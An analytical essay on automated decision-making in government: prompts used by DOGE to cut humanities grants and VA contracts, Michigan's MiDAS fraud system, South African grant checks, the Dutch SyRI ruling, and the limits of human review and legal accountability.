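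In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge McMahon describes how officials chose grants. One of them, Justin Fox, searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "equality" and "gay", and sorted some of the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". Then, for each grant that staff had rated N/A, he gave ChatGPT the short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer in under 120 characters, beginning with "Yes." or "No." and followed by a brief explanation.

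Fox did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. He and his colleague, Nate Cavanaugh, did not read the grant applications.

One of the grants was for "How the City Became Plastic", a history of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to rewrite their building codes and waste programmes between 1950 and 1980. ChatGPT answered "Yes", explained that the industry had influenced city officials, and added the tag "#DEI". The answer was plainly wrong, because the explanation has nothing to do with diversity under any ordinary definition.

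Another grant funded a study of how the Chinese government persecutes the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. ChatGPT also classified it as DEI, presumably because it concerned an ethnic and religious group. The fault lies mainly with the question, because the words "at all" made any connection enough. A study of a persecuted minority does relate to diversity in some sense, so a more accurate model might have given the same answer.

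Each part of Fox's procedure settled something that the designer of a risk score would also have to decide:

| Fox's choice | What it settled | A more neutral choice |
|---|---|---|
| "At all" | How strong a connection is enough (the threshold) | Ask whether DEI is the project's main purpose |
| "DEI" without a definition | What the tool is looking for (the label) | A written definition, with examples that do and don't count |
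| A short description | The evidence (the inputs) | The full application |
| "Yes" or "No" | What happens in doubtful cases | Allow "unclear" and send those cases to a specialist |
| Checking grants rated N/A | Which mistakes the check can find | Check a sample of grants with every rating |

Fox looked for additions among grants that staff had rated N/A, so his check could lengthen the list of grants to cancel but could not correct a grant that staff had wrongly rated "high".

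McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred DOGE wanted reasons to cancel grants, and had supplied them. That is possible, but nobody seems to have tested it. A researcher could give the same model the same descriptions, with the words "at all" removed from the prompt or a definition added, and count how many answers changed.

The link between the prompt and its output is unusually well documented, because the court had the question, the descriptions and the answers. It is much less clear that the answers determined which grants survived. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its cancellation lists and spared only about 40 awarded under President Biden, mostly for archives such as the papers of George Washington. The endowment's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, testified that the aim was "a clean slate". Another senior official recalled the DOGE team making clear that they wanted to cancel any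 grant that didn't fit the new administration's priorities, not only those related to DEI. A better prompt might therefore have saved very few grants.

ChatGPT's answers seem to have been used more to justify cutting grants than to choose which ones to cut. On 1 April, McDonald, who did not know that ChatGPT had written the answers, asked Fox to keep funding projects whose "DEI Rationale" showed no connection to DEI. Fox and Cavanaugh refused. If the answers had decided which grants to cut, those projects should have kept their funding.

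The government defended the cancellations as a lawful way to carry out the president's orders and reduce spending, and said that McDonald had made the final decisions. It also argued that a grant is a contract, so the dispute belonged in a special court for money claims against the government. On 7 May 2026 McMahon rejected these arguments. She ruled that the cancellations violated the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. She also found that DOGE had no legal power to select and cancel the grants by any method, so using a careful prompt would not have avoided this objection.

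### The "munchable" contracts

Sahil Lavingia, a DOGE engineer with no experience of government or health care, wrote a longer prompt for the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals and pays benefits for veterans. He started work on 17 March 2025 and had a first version of his script the next day. The script used a language model to find contracts the department could cancel, which he called "munchable". The non-profit newsroom ProPublica obtained the code and its list of more than 2,000 flagged contracts.

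The script went through each contract twice. On the first pass, the model extracted basic facts such as the contract number and total value. On the second, it classified the contract as munchable or not. Each time, the model received only the first 10,000 characters, a few pages of what could be a long document. Lavingia told ProPublica that he had to use an older model because the department already had a contract for it. Newer models could have processed more than 50 times as much text.

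In its first pass, the model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or about $37 billion in total, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The correct amounts were available in a public database, so Lavingia did not need a language model to find them. He acknowledged the errors and said the department's staff later corrected them.

The prompt for the second pass included an instruction to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, but no information about how a hospital works, which contracts the law required or what a reasonable price was. The model flagged internet connections because they were "multiple layers removed" from patients. It flagged hundreds of others because the prompt listed their services as easy for the department's own staff to take over. At the time, the department had a hiring freeze and was planning to cut around 80,000 jobs.

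One contract covered the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which nurses use to move patients safely. The model found none of the basic facts it had been asked to extract and entered "not found" in every field. It then classified the contract as munchable because it had no evidence that the work was essential. The full contract described the lifts as critical safety devices. The system counted its failure to find information against the contract, just as HMRC's first rollout treated a missing flight record as evidence of emigration.

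Lavingia revised the prompt as he went along. ProPublica found that the only clarifications responding to past errors addressed cases where the model had flagged too few contracts. Nobody appears to have added an instruction that hospitals need internet access. Lavingia thought one set of instructions probably came from a session in which a DOGE colleague complained that the script was not "aggressive enough". These revisions are direct evidence of one-sided error correction, which is usually hard to document.

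Lavingia conceded that "mistakes were made", and blamed a lack of time and proper tools. The president had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and Lavingia thought it was impossible to check some 90,000 of them by hand in that time. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. He said he had passed the list to the department's employees with the "munchable" contracts at the top, and that no contract ended without human review. The department called the exercise a "commonsense precedent". It said contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times, and that it would not cancel services to veterans without a contingency plan.

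ProPublica identified at least two dozen contracts on the list that the department had cancelled, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. But this overlap is weak evidence that the script caused the cancellations. The department said it had 76,000 contracts and had cancelled nearly 600. If it had picked those 600 at random, about 16 would have been among the 2,000 the script flagged (600 × 2,000/76,000), which is not much less than two dozen. The true overlap may be far larger, because the department had not published a full list of cancellations. Some cancellations may also predate the script, since DOGE was already picking out contracts before Lavingia arrived.

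The model often repeated the prompt's phrases in its explanations, so the prompt clearly shaped the list. It is unclear whether the list affected the department's decisions. To find out, an investigator would need the full, dated record of cancellations and the reviewers' reasons for keeping or ending each contract.

### From contracts to benefit claims

The two American prompts affected grantees and contractors, not benefit claimants. A government has more freedom to choose which services to buy than to decide who receives a benefit guaranteed by law. The humanities ruling would be of limited help to a wrongly accused claimant, because much of it concerns freedom of speech and DOGE's lack of authority over grants. Grantees also had large professional associations to sue on their behalf. Some grantees still faced the kind of loss that claimants do. McMahon describes a professor who said the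 endowment had required her to take a year's leave from her job to work on her book. The endowment then cancelled her $60,000 grant four weeks before the leave was due to start.

A prompt can turn an official's preference into a result in government decisions too. Suppose an agency asks a model whether anything in a claimant's file relates "at all" to undeclared income. Of 1,000 claimants, 20 are hiding income, and another 300 have an innocent entry such as a birthday gift or a repaid loan. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would flag all 320, and 94% of the flags would be wrong. A better model would not fix this, because the error comes from the question.

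A prompt can also be harder to trace than a scoring table. ICE announced its scoring changes in memos to field offices and kept earlier versions of its rules, which researchers eventually obtained. Lavingia published his script, but Fox's question became public only through the lawsuit. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. It produced about 3,700 more after the judge ordered it to complete the record.

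The Department of Veterans Affairs was already considering AI for benefits when Lavingia wrote his script. The department receives more than 2 million disability claims a year and takes 130 days on average to decide one. ProPublica reported that in March 2025 a senior official wrote to DOGE about a pilot that had processed 3% of recent claims in under 30 days, and set a goal of 30% or more. Faster decisions would help many veterans, but if the department used a prompt that treated missing evidence as Lavingia's did, it could quickly refuse a veteran whose service records were incomplete.

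## Why do human review and appeals miss the errors?

ICE, the Department of Veterans Affairs, HMRC and DWP have all defended their systems by saying that staff make the decisions. Citizens can usually appeal as well. But errors can still get through when no official looks at the case, when the official goes along with the software, or when the citizen has no way to submit the fact that would settle the matter. An agency therefore can't rely on officials and tribunals to catch the mistakes of a crude system.

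### Michigan's overnight fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a program called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud, decide who was guilty and collect the money. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, an opinion in a lawsuit by five claimants, describes how it worked. The program followed "logic trees", chains of fixed rules that the agency had written:

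1. MiDAS compared the wages that employers had reported with what claimants had reported, and flagged any discrepancy.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire. People who had chosen electronic correspondence had 10 days to answer, and people who used paper had 14.
3. If no answer arrived in time, the rules required a finding that the claimant had intentionally lied or hidden information. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the claimant also indicated that she had not meant to mislead anyone.
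4. MiDAS demanded the overpaid benefit plus a penalty of two to four times that amount.
5. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, the agency took her tax refunds and then part of her wages.

Fraud requires intent, and nothing in the program could assess intent.

Many of the discrepancies arose because the agency averaged wages, as Robodebt did, but over a 13-week quarter instead of a year. The agency's penalties were much harsher than Robodebt's. A fourfold penalty adds $8,400 to a false debt of $2,100, whereas Robodebt's penalty would have added $210.

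The questionnaires often went to people who had no reason to expect them. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. The following May, an employee opened a fraud case against her, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account and emailed her to check it. She did not answer, and later admitted that she had periodically deleted the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming. A year later the agency used MiDAS to find her guilty of fraud because she had not responded, and billed her for $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties. The agency's new questionnaire did not warn people that failing to respond would lead to a fraud finding.

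Another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, had moved, and the agency wrote to her old address. Its records mark the decisions against her as "batch", the label for automatic steps. They followed one another within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. Mendyk had misreported her wages, though she said it was a mistake. The agency demanded $32,748, but she eventually signed a settlement admitting fraud and agreeing to pay $6,793.70. A person reading her file might have reached a similar result without first demanding the larger sum.

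Employees took part in some of these cases, and two of the companies that had worked on MiDAS argued that the plaintiffs' cases were therefore not fully automated. The judge was not persuaded, because staff applied the same logic trees as the program. An employee who has to find fraud whenever a form is missing will make the same errors as the software.

The agency's staff had once been more lenient. A consulting firm, CSG, complained that "staff is reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they thought such a finding was too punitive, and it advised the agency to change this culture. It also suggested removing answers from the questionnaire that led to findings of innocence, such as one about whether the overpayment was a mistake. The agency did not consistently follow two other CSG recommendations that would have helped claimants: explaining the accusation clearly on the form and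 having an examiner review each decision the software recommended.

### What the 93% figure measures

MiDAS is best known for being wrong 93% of the time, a figure from a review that the agency carried out with the US Department of Labor. According to Michigan Building Trades (2017), the state re-examined 22,427 of 53,633 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 (93%) of those it re-examined. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the same percentage.

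According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found that only 8% of fraud findings survived an appeal. That gives an "error rate" of 92%, which is similar to the earlier figure but covers a different group. People who appeal may have better cases than those who don't, so this figure alone could not show how often MiDAS was wrong.

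Michigan's unemployment agency later reviewed all the fraud findings that nobody had appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the results.

| Fraud findings | Number reviewed | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Computer only, first review | 22,427 | 93% |
| Computer only, all cases without an appeal | 40,195 | 85% |
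| Started by computer, then sent to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The best estimate of the overall error rate for the fully automated findings is therefore 85%. If the first 22,427 cases are part of the 40,195, the agency must have overturned about 74% of the rest.

These errors concern whether claimants committed fraud, not whether they were overpaid. The agency said that in most of the reversals, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat. That is hard to reconcile with its own interim results for cases in which staff had been involved. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of the reversals in those cases to averaging wages over a quarter, a method the Department of Labor had since disallowed. For those claimants, the agency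 often had no good evidence of an overpayment either.

Decisions involving an investigator were wrong 44% of the time, compared with 85% for those without one. Some of this difference may reflect which cases the agency sent to investigators. Even so, 44% is a very high error rate for a process that involves a person, and it is consistent with the judge's description of staff working from the same rules.

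People appealed only about 5,000 fraud findings, roughly 7% of the total. The agency eventually overturned 70% of the rest, or about 44,000, so most people who did not appeal had strong cases. Many did not learn of the accusation in time. The notices included the 30-day limit but not the fact that the agency could accept a late appeal for a good reason. Those who did appeal joined a queue that peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17 (2016).

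The agency switched off the automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, and Michigan later banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies identified by a computer.

### Do officials defer to software?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite signs that it is wrong. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants made an employment decision about fictional teachers. They saw a prediction of each teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that cast doubt on the prediction.

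In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's first experiment, 605 people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than a human expert's. The second, with 904 people, found the same and also varied whether the unfavourable advice was about a teacher from an ethnic minority. Participants followed the advice more readily when it matched a stereotype, whether it came from software or a person. The researchers call this "selective adherence". The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants, who neither deferred more to the algorithm than to the expert nor followed stereotypes. The researchers suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, which had just brought down the government, had made officials more alert to discrimination.

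These results are evidence against the idea that officials are especially deferential to computers. They do not show that officials are good at catching errors, since people could follow bad advice equally often whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. Participants also had no backlog of cases and no manager to answer to.

The American immigration officers also seem to have shown selective adherence, accepting the software's advice when it agreed with what they already wanted to do. They often overrode its advice to release people but almost never its advice to detain them. A reviewer who does this can remove a system's lenient mistakes and leave the harsh ones in place.

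A newer experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), tested whether people can reject a biased system's advice. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one its designers had programmed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Someone who sees one recommendation at a time can't see a pattern that only appears across hundreds of cases.

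In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require some form of human oversight. He argues that most people cannot do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies do harm by making faulty systems look safe. An agency can buy a poor tool, assign an employee to oversee it and then blame the employee for the tool's mistakes. Green would require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before the public and its representatives approve the system.

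His proposal would slow down useful tools along with harmful ones, and it is unclear how much evidence would be enough. But an agency can easily gather some of that evidence by adding cases with known errors to its reviewers' work and counting how many they catch.

### One click to accept

A tool's interface can make its recommendations easier to accept than to reject. The UK Home Office uses a program called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends cases or actions to immigration staff. In November 2024 the Guardian described a training manual that the campaign group Privacy International had obtained after a long freedom-of-information dispute. According to the manual, an official who rejects a recommendation has to tick boxes and write an explanation, while one who accepts it only has to click a button and confirm that other Home Office records are up to date.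 The Home Office said that a caseworker reviews every recommendation on its merits.

The manual supports the claim that rejecting a recommendation takes more work, but it can't show how often caseworkers accept a bad one. Outsiders still know little about the tool. *Automated Discrimination*, a study for the Open Rights Group (Chiusi, 2026), calls it "opaque" and reports that officials routinely cite national security when they refuse requests for information about immigration technology.

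Daily targets can put officials under pressure to accept the software's recommendations, even if nobody orders them to. If accepting a recommendation takes five minutes and rejecting one takes 25, an official with a target of 60 cases a day can meet it in five hours by accepting everything, but would need seven hours to reject just six.

CSG's plan for MiDAS had the same imbalance. If an examiner disagreed with the software, the case would go to a manager for approval. The plan mentioned no such step for an examiner who agreed.

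Asking staff to explain why they override a tool can reveal faults in the software and discourages arbitrary decisions, such as the Monday overrides that Pokharel and Das found in a homelessness service. An agency could keep these advantages by asking for a short reason whether staff accept or override the tool's output, or by asking for reasons in a random sample of accepted cases.

### South Africa's appeals without new evidence

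In South Africa, citizens knew about decisions on the Social Relief of Distress grant and could appeal, but the rules excluded the evidence they needed. The grant pays R370 a month, about $23, to some 8 million adults with little or no income. Applicants must have less than R624 a month. The government introduced the grant in May 2020, during the pandemic, and later made online applications compulsory.

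SASSA, the agency that pays the grant, first checked applicants against government databases of taxpayers, students with state aid and people with unemployment insurance. The databases were out of date. Tax data could lag by 18 months, and employers did not always report that someone had left. A SASSA manager, Brenton van Vrede, admitted to the investigative group Open Secrets that "a lot of people got excluded that should not have been excluded". A 2021 report by university researchers and a Treasury team estimated that the checks wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or 35%. These errors may have accounted for almost all rejections at the time.

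SASSA then turned to the banks. Abby May (2026) explains in *Digital Profiteers (Part One)* that SASSA sends them a file of applicants every month. The banks add up everything paid into each applicant's account during the previous month and report whether the total exceeds R624. If a bank's answer conflicts with a database, the bank's answer prevails.

But not every deposit is income. Buhle Sibya, an unemployed mother, received the grant until January 2023, when SASSA refused it because the bank check had found extra income. According to her testimony, the only money she had received was R1,000 towards her mother's burial. Other applicants share an account with relatives or hold money for someone else. If a man with R400 gives it to his wife for groceries, the check can count it as income for both of them.

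When people complained, SASSA's technical staff asked the bank's technical staff whether the program had made a mistake. Van Vrede thought errors were unlikely, because the program only "sums up all the money that came into your bank account". The addition was probably correct, and Sibya did not dispute it, but nobody could find out by checking the program that the R1,000 was for a funeral.

The formal appeal had the same gap. Under the regulations, an applicant could appeal online to an independent tribunal within 90 days, but "may not submit any evidence or information" that SASSA had not received with the application. The application form had no place for extra documents, so someone in Sibya's position could not send the tribunal a death certificate or an undertaker's receipt.

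*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the organisations challenging the system told the court that 99% of appeals fail and that the databases wrongly exclude 33% of people. A 99% failure rate could mean that nearly all the first decisions were correct, or that the tribunal looked at the same numbers and reached the same answer. In Michigan, where hearings could bring out new facts, judges changed 41% of the agency's decisions of all kinds in the year to September 2016. The two programmes are too different for a close comparison, but neither appeal rate measures how many decisions were wrong. An agency can only find that out by rechecking cases that nobody appealed.

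### The High Court ruling and the government's appeal

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court in 2023. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court of South Africa ruled for them on almost every point. He declared that the online-only rule, the database checks, the bank checks and the ban on new evidence were unconstitutional. He also defined "income" as money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, which would exclude a contribution to a funeral.

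Twala found the bank checks hostile in purpose as well as effect, concluding that the government had persisted with them to reduce the number of beneficiaries and save money. The government estimated that 18.3 million people had incomes below the threshold but budgeted for only 10.5 million. The Treasury denied any ulterior motive and said the checks were meant to prevent fraud and waste. The budget figures support Twala's view that the government expected many eligible people to go without. They are weaker evidence that officials designed the checks to exclude them, since the databases would have been just as outdated under a generous budget.

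His remedy also has a weakness, because it removes both the database and bank checks and leaves only the grant applicant's declaration and a questionnaire. The applicants in the case had proposed a narrower remedy, in which SASSA would disregard the bank results only until it had fixed the faults. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley, in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), reads the case as a call for caution and monitoring, and does not think automated decisions are inherently unlawful.

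The government appealed, which suspended the ruling, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The government's lawyers said that wrongly excluded people could appeal and have their information corrected (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). But the government had conceded in the High Court that the appeal process was too narrow and did not allow further evidence. The lawyers also argued that replacing the software with people would cause "administrative paralysis", with about 15 million people on the system. The Treasury warned that a larger grant and a higher income threshold could cost up to R139 billion a year.

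The judges asked why people who cannot afford a phone should have to apply online. They had still not ruled by 25 November, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). The government says it can't finalise a permanent replacement for the SRD grant until they rule. SASSA's contracts with six banks run until July 2027 and extend the checks to other grants, such as pensions and disability grants.

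### When review works

Michigan's review is good evidence that officials can find errors. The agency that had made the fraud findings overturned most of them once it dropped averaging and told staff to look at each case. Some corrections took little work. In the interim results for cases with staff involvement, 15% of the reversals happened because the agency reached the claimant and got new information. Another 7.5% relied on documents that had arrived after the original decision and were already in the file.

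Reviewers can also catch errors as they occur. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied the child neglect hotline in Allegheny County, where a technical fault had made the model show staff some wrong scores. Staff did not know about the fault, but they followed the wrong scores less often than the correct ones, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to disagree. They had information about the allegations and the family that did not depend on the score. When a questionnaire went unanswered in Michigan, employees lacked such information, and a rule that treated silence as fraud left them no freedom to disagree.

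Citizens also need access to the data. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) collects 168 legal disputes over algorithms from 19 countries, in areas including benefits, housing and employment. Challengers won 101 of the 109 resolved cases (93%) in which they obtained at least some evidence of how the system had behaved, but only 1 of the 11 in which they obtained none. Stewart warns that the difference almost certainly reflects which cases reach court and which challengers have good lawyers. He also coded all the cases himself, and 11 is a small number. Even so, challengers in these cases rarely won without evidence of how the system had behaved.

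Stewart proposes a right to rerun a decision with a changed input. Sibya could have asked whether she would have qualified without the R1,000 deposit. If the answer was yes, the only question left would have been what the deposit was for, which one document could have settled. She would not have needed to see the banks' code. Such a right would not help people like Cahoo, who did not read the accusation.

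Reviewers also need time, and agencies usually automate because they are short of it. South Africa's warning about paralysis is right if officials have to examine everyone. Checking 15 million people a month at ten minutes each would take 2.5 million hours, the full-time work of nearly 17,000 employees. But officials could review only disputed refusals. If 2% of the 15 million disputed a refusal each month and each case took half an hour, SASSA would need about 1,000 reviewers. That is expensive but possible, and SASSA would need fewer if the automatic check stopped counting funeral money as income.

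Even a good review can come too late if payments have already stopped. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that welfare recipients have a right to a hearing before the state ends their benefits. The court reasoned that people with no money for food and rent are in a poor position to fight a bureaucracy. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it declined to extend the rule to disability benefits. It told judges to weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how much another safeguard would reduce that risk, and the cost to the government.

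HMRC's Child Benefit figures illustrate that test. If a dispute lasts eight weeks and the benefit is £25 a week, £200 is at stake in each case. Of every 100 claims suspended in the first rollout, 38 were wrong and 59 were right. Paying everyone during the dispute would have cost £7,600 in wrong payments, whereas suspending everyone withheld £11,800 from entitled families. In the pilot, 54 of every 100 were wrong and 39 were not found to be wrong, so the sums are £10,800 and £7,800, and suspension looks better on money alone. HMRC can correct either kind of mistake later, since it backdates payments and can reclaim overpayments. It can wait eight weeks for £200 more easily than most families can, although it may never recover the money from a family that really has moved abroad.

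## Who can be held to account, and how?

In 2017 Patti Jo Cahoo and other Michigan claimants sued three contractors and 19 employees of the state's unemployment agency over MiDAS, the program that had found them guilty of fraud. By 2023 the courts had dismissed all the employees from the lawsuit.

The questionnaire at the centre of the case, which led to a finding of fraud when people did not reply, shows why it is hard to hold one person responsible. The Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the federal appeal court's last ruling on the employees, describes their roles. Clayton Tierney, the head of the agency's modernisation office, led the project. A team under Susan Easton drafted the questionnaire and the fraud notices. Stephen Geskey took over the policy group around the time of the launch in October 2013, and Sharon Moffett-Massey became director of the agency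 the following April. The trial court, the Eastern District of Michigan, wrote that the contractors CSG and FAST had also "played key roles".

Everyone on this list has a plausible defence. Easton's team wrote a form, the programmers coded the rules they were given, CSG gave advice the agency could have ignored, and the director inherited a running system. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the "problem of many hands" in 1980.

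Responsibility is even harder to assign when time passes between a design choice and its effects. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, points out that an organisation often adopts a system after other people have made important choices about it, and that the effects of those choices may appear only in use. He adds that officials may follow a computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility. The agency can then hold a caseworker responsible for a decision that the caseworker can attribute to the software.

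Victims may want to use a court or a new law to stop the system, get compensation, find out how it worked or have someone punished. Achieving one of these aims often doesn't help with the rest.

### The SyRI ruling

Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI) was a Dutch system for finding fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. Municipalities, benefit agencies and the tax authority could pool 17 categories of records, including work, property, housing and past penalties. The legal scholars van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, reconstructed the process:

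1. The participating bodies and the ministry of social affairs chose a risk model, which was a set of warning signs.
2. The bodies sent their records to a foundation, which replaced names with codes and linked the files.
3. The foundation compared the linked files with the model. Each warning sign carried points, and a case became a potential hit if its total reached a threshold.
4. The foundation restored the identities in the suspicious cases and sent them to the ministry.
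5. Analysts at the ministry decided which people were worth investigating and issued "risk reports" on them, which could stay in a register for two years.

The government told the court that rarer warning signs earned more points, but rarity alone is poor evidence of fraud. One of the government's examples was a person with several garages and vehicles. If 1% of honest claimants and 1% of fraudsters fit that description, fitting it doesn't make fraud any more likely. A sign found in 20% of honest claimants and 60% of fraudsters is common, but it triples the odds of fraud. The government said that rarity was only one factor and that inspectors had validated the model, but it published nothing that would let anyone check.

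A group of civil rights organisations sued in 2018, and a large trade union joined them. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court tested the law behind SyRI against Article 8 of that convention, which protects private life. The state may interfere with private life for a legitimate purpose, but it must strike a fair balance.

The court accepted that fraud was a serious problem and that linking records was a suitable way to look for it. It did not require proof that SyRI worked. But it ruled that the law did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting privacy, mainly because nobody outside the government could verify what the system did. The state had withheld the risk model even from the judges, arguing that citizens who knew the warning signs would adjust their behaviour. It also had no duty to tell people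 that SyRI had processed their data or that a risk report on them existed, so they could hardly defend themselves.

The state confirmed at the hearing that it had used SyRI only in "problem districts". The judges saw a risk of bias against poor people and immigrants, and without seeing the model they could not tell whether the safeguards removed that risk. They did not consider a check by the ministry's own analysts sufficient. They also objected that no independent body reviewed in advance whether a project needed all the data it combined.

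In the SyRI case, the court in effect put the burden of proof on the state, which lost because it would not produce the evidence. The court never found that SyRI had discriminated or flagged the wrong people. The ruling is therefore useful to people who challenge a secret system, since they seldom have evidence of its errors.

The government did not appeal the SyRI judgment, according to Privacy First, one of the claimants, so it is final. But van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius consider its immediate effects limited, because it depends heavily on the facts of the case. The court wrote that risk profiles do not in themselves violate Article 8, and it left in place a more general provision that lets the same bodies exchange data. The government had carried out only five SyRI projects under the law. Rotterdam stopped using SyRI in 2019 but kept its own welfare model until 2021, and Amsterdam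 went on developing Smart Check. In 2024 the Dutch Senate approved a broader law on data sharing between public bodies, which opponents had nicknamed "Super SyRI".

The government could have avoided the defeat. The data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on bills, had both criticised the plans in 2014 for hardly limiting the data SyRI could collect, but Parliament adopted the law without a debate.

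### The state of Michigan paid, but its officials did not

In *Bauserman*, the other main lawsuit over MiDAS, claimants sued the unemployment agency itself. They filed the case in the state courts in 2015, after the agency had seized their wages and tax refunds.

The first obstacle to the suit was a filing deadline. In 2019 Michigan's highest court ruled that the suit was in time, but only for people whose money the agency first took on or after 9 March 2015, 17 months after MiDAS started. The court also had to decide whether people could claim damages for a breach of the state constitution, and in July 2022 it ruled by four votes to three that they could if state law offered no other remedy. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) reports that about 40,000 workers were affected.

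The Michigan Supreme Court also held that the state can be liable for what its agents do, whether or not they are following official policy. This largely solves the problem of many hands for the victims, who no longer have to show which employee wrote the harmful rule.

The State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement that October, subject to court approval. Divided among 40,000 people, that would be $500 each. The 2019 deadline ruling left the earliest victims with nothing from this lawsuit, so payments to the others should have been larger. The state had already refunded some of the money it took.

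People harmed by a federal agency are in a weaker position. The Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022) contrasts *Bauserman* with *Egbert v. Boule*, a US Supreme Court decision from the same summer that almost ended damages lawsuits brought directly under the federal constitution unless Congress has authorised them. A court can still stop an unlawful federal programme, as one did in the case of the cancelled humanities grants.

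A federal statute authorises such lawsuits against state officials, and the plaintiffs in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* relied on it. But officials can claim qualified immunity, which protects them from paying damages unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. This defence failed at first. In 2019, the Sixth Circuit allowed the central claim to proceed because the plaintiffs alleged that the agency had ended benefits and seized money without a prior hearing. *Goldberg v. Kelly* had established the right to such a hearing for welfare payments almost 50 years earlier.

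The trial court then refused to let the plaintiffs represent everyone MiDAS had accused, which left a handful of individual claims. In 2021 the Eastern District of Michigan dismissed the claims against employees who had not helped develop the agency's policies or forms. It allowed only the claims against Geskey and Moffett-Massey over the questionnaires and notices to go to trial.

In June 2023 the appeal court gave the two supervisors immunity as well, by two votes to one. The evidence showed that the remaining plaintiffs had already stopped collecting benefits when the agency accused them. The agency took their money months or years later, after sending notices that allowed 30 days to object. The majority knew of no earlier case that clearly made such notices unlawful. It also could not hold the supervisors responsible for letters that never arrived, because nobody had produced evidence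 that they controlled delivery, and the statute does not make supervisors liable for what their staff do.

The majority wrote that letting a program make fraud findings that depend on a person's intent "does not make sense", but added that it would have reached the same result if employees had run the whole process. Judge Alice Batchelder dissented. She thought the injury occurred when the agency issued the fraud finding, before people had a real chance to answer it. She called the two supervisors "the masters of the entire MiDAS program" and wanted a jury to decide what they had done.

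Qualified immunity is a particular obstacle for victims of a new kind of system, because they are unlikely to find an earlier case like their own. The majority also declined to decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional, so a supervisor who approves similar forms in future can still argue that the law is unclear.

Claims against two of the contractors were still pending at the time of that ruling. Stewart's collection of disputes lists the case as "ongoing", its label for cases still pending in December 2024.

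### Access to the code and the evidence

Spain's Supreme Court dealt with secrecy more directly than the court in The Hague. Electricity companies in Spain use a government program called BOSCO to check whether customers qualify for a discount for vulnerable households. Civio, a non-profit that campaigns for open government, found that the program was rejecting people who were entitled to the discount, and asked for the source code in 2018. The government refused, citing intellectual property and later security, and lower courts agreed. In September 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio access to the code. It said that the public's right to information extends to programs that determine citizens' rights, and that neither objection justified complete secrecy.

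Access to code is especially useful for a program like BOSCO, whose code consists of the rules it applies. A lawyer and a programmer could compare each condition with the regulation and find the mistake. The Dutch government's worry about cheating hardly applies here, because the conditions for the discount are already public. To check a trained risk score, an outsider would need the fitted model and probably some data. Checking a language model would require the prompt, the case file and the exact version of the model. The ruling took seven years, and someone who had wrongly lost the discount in 2018 needed help much sooner.

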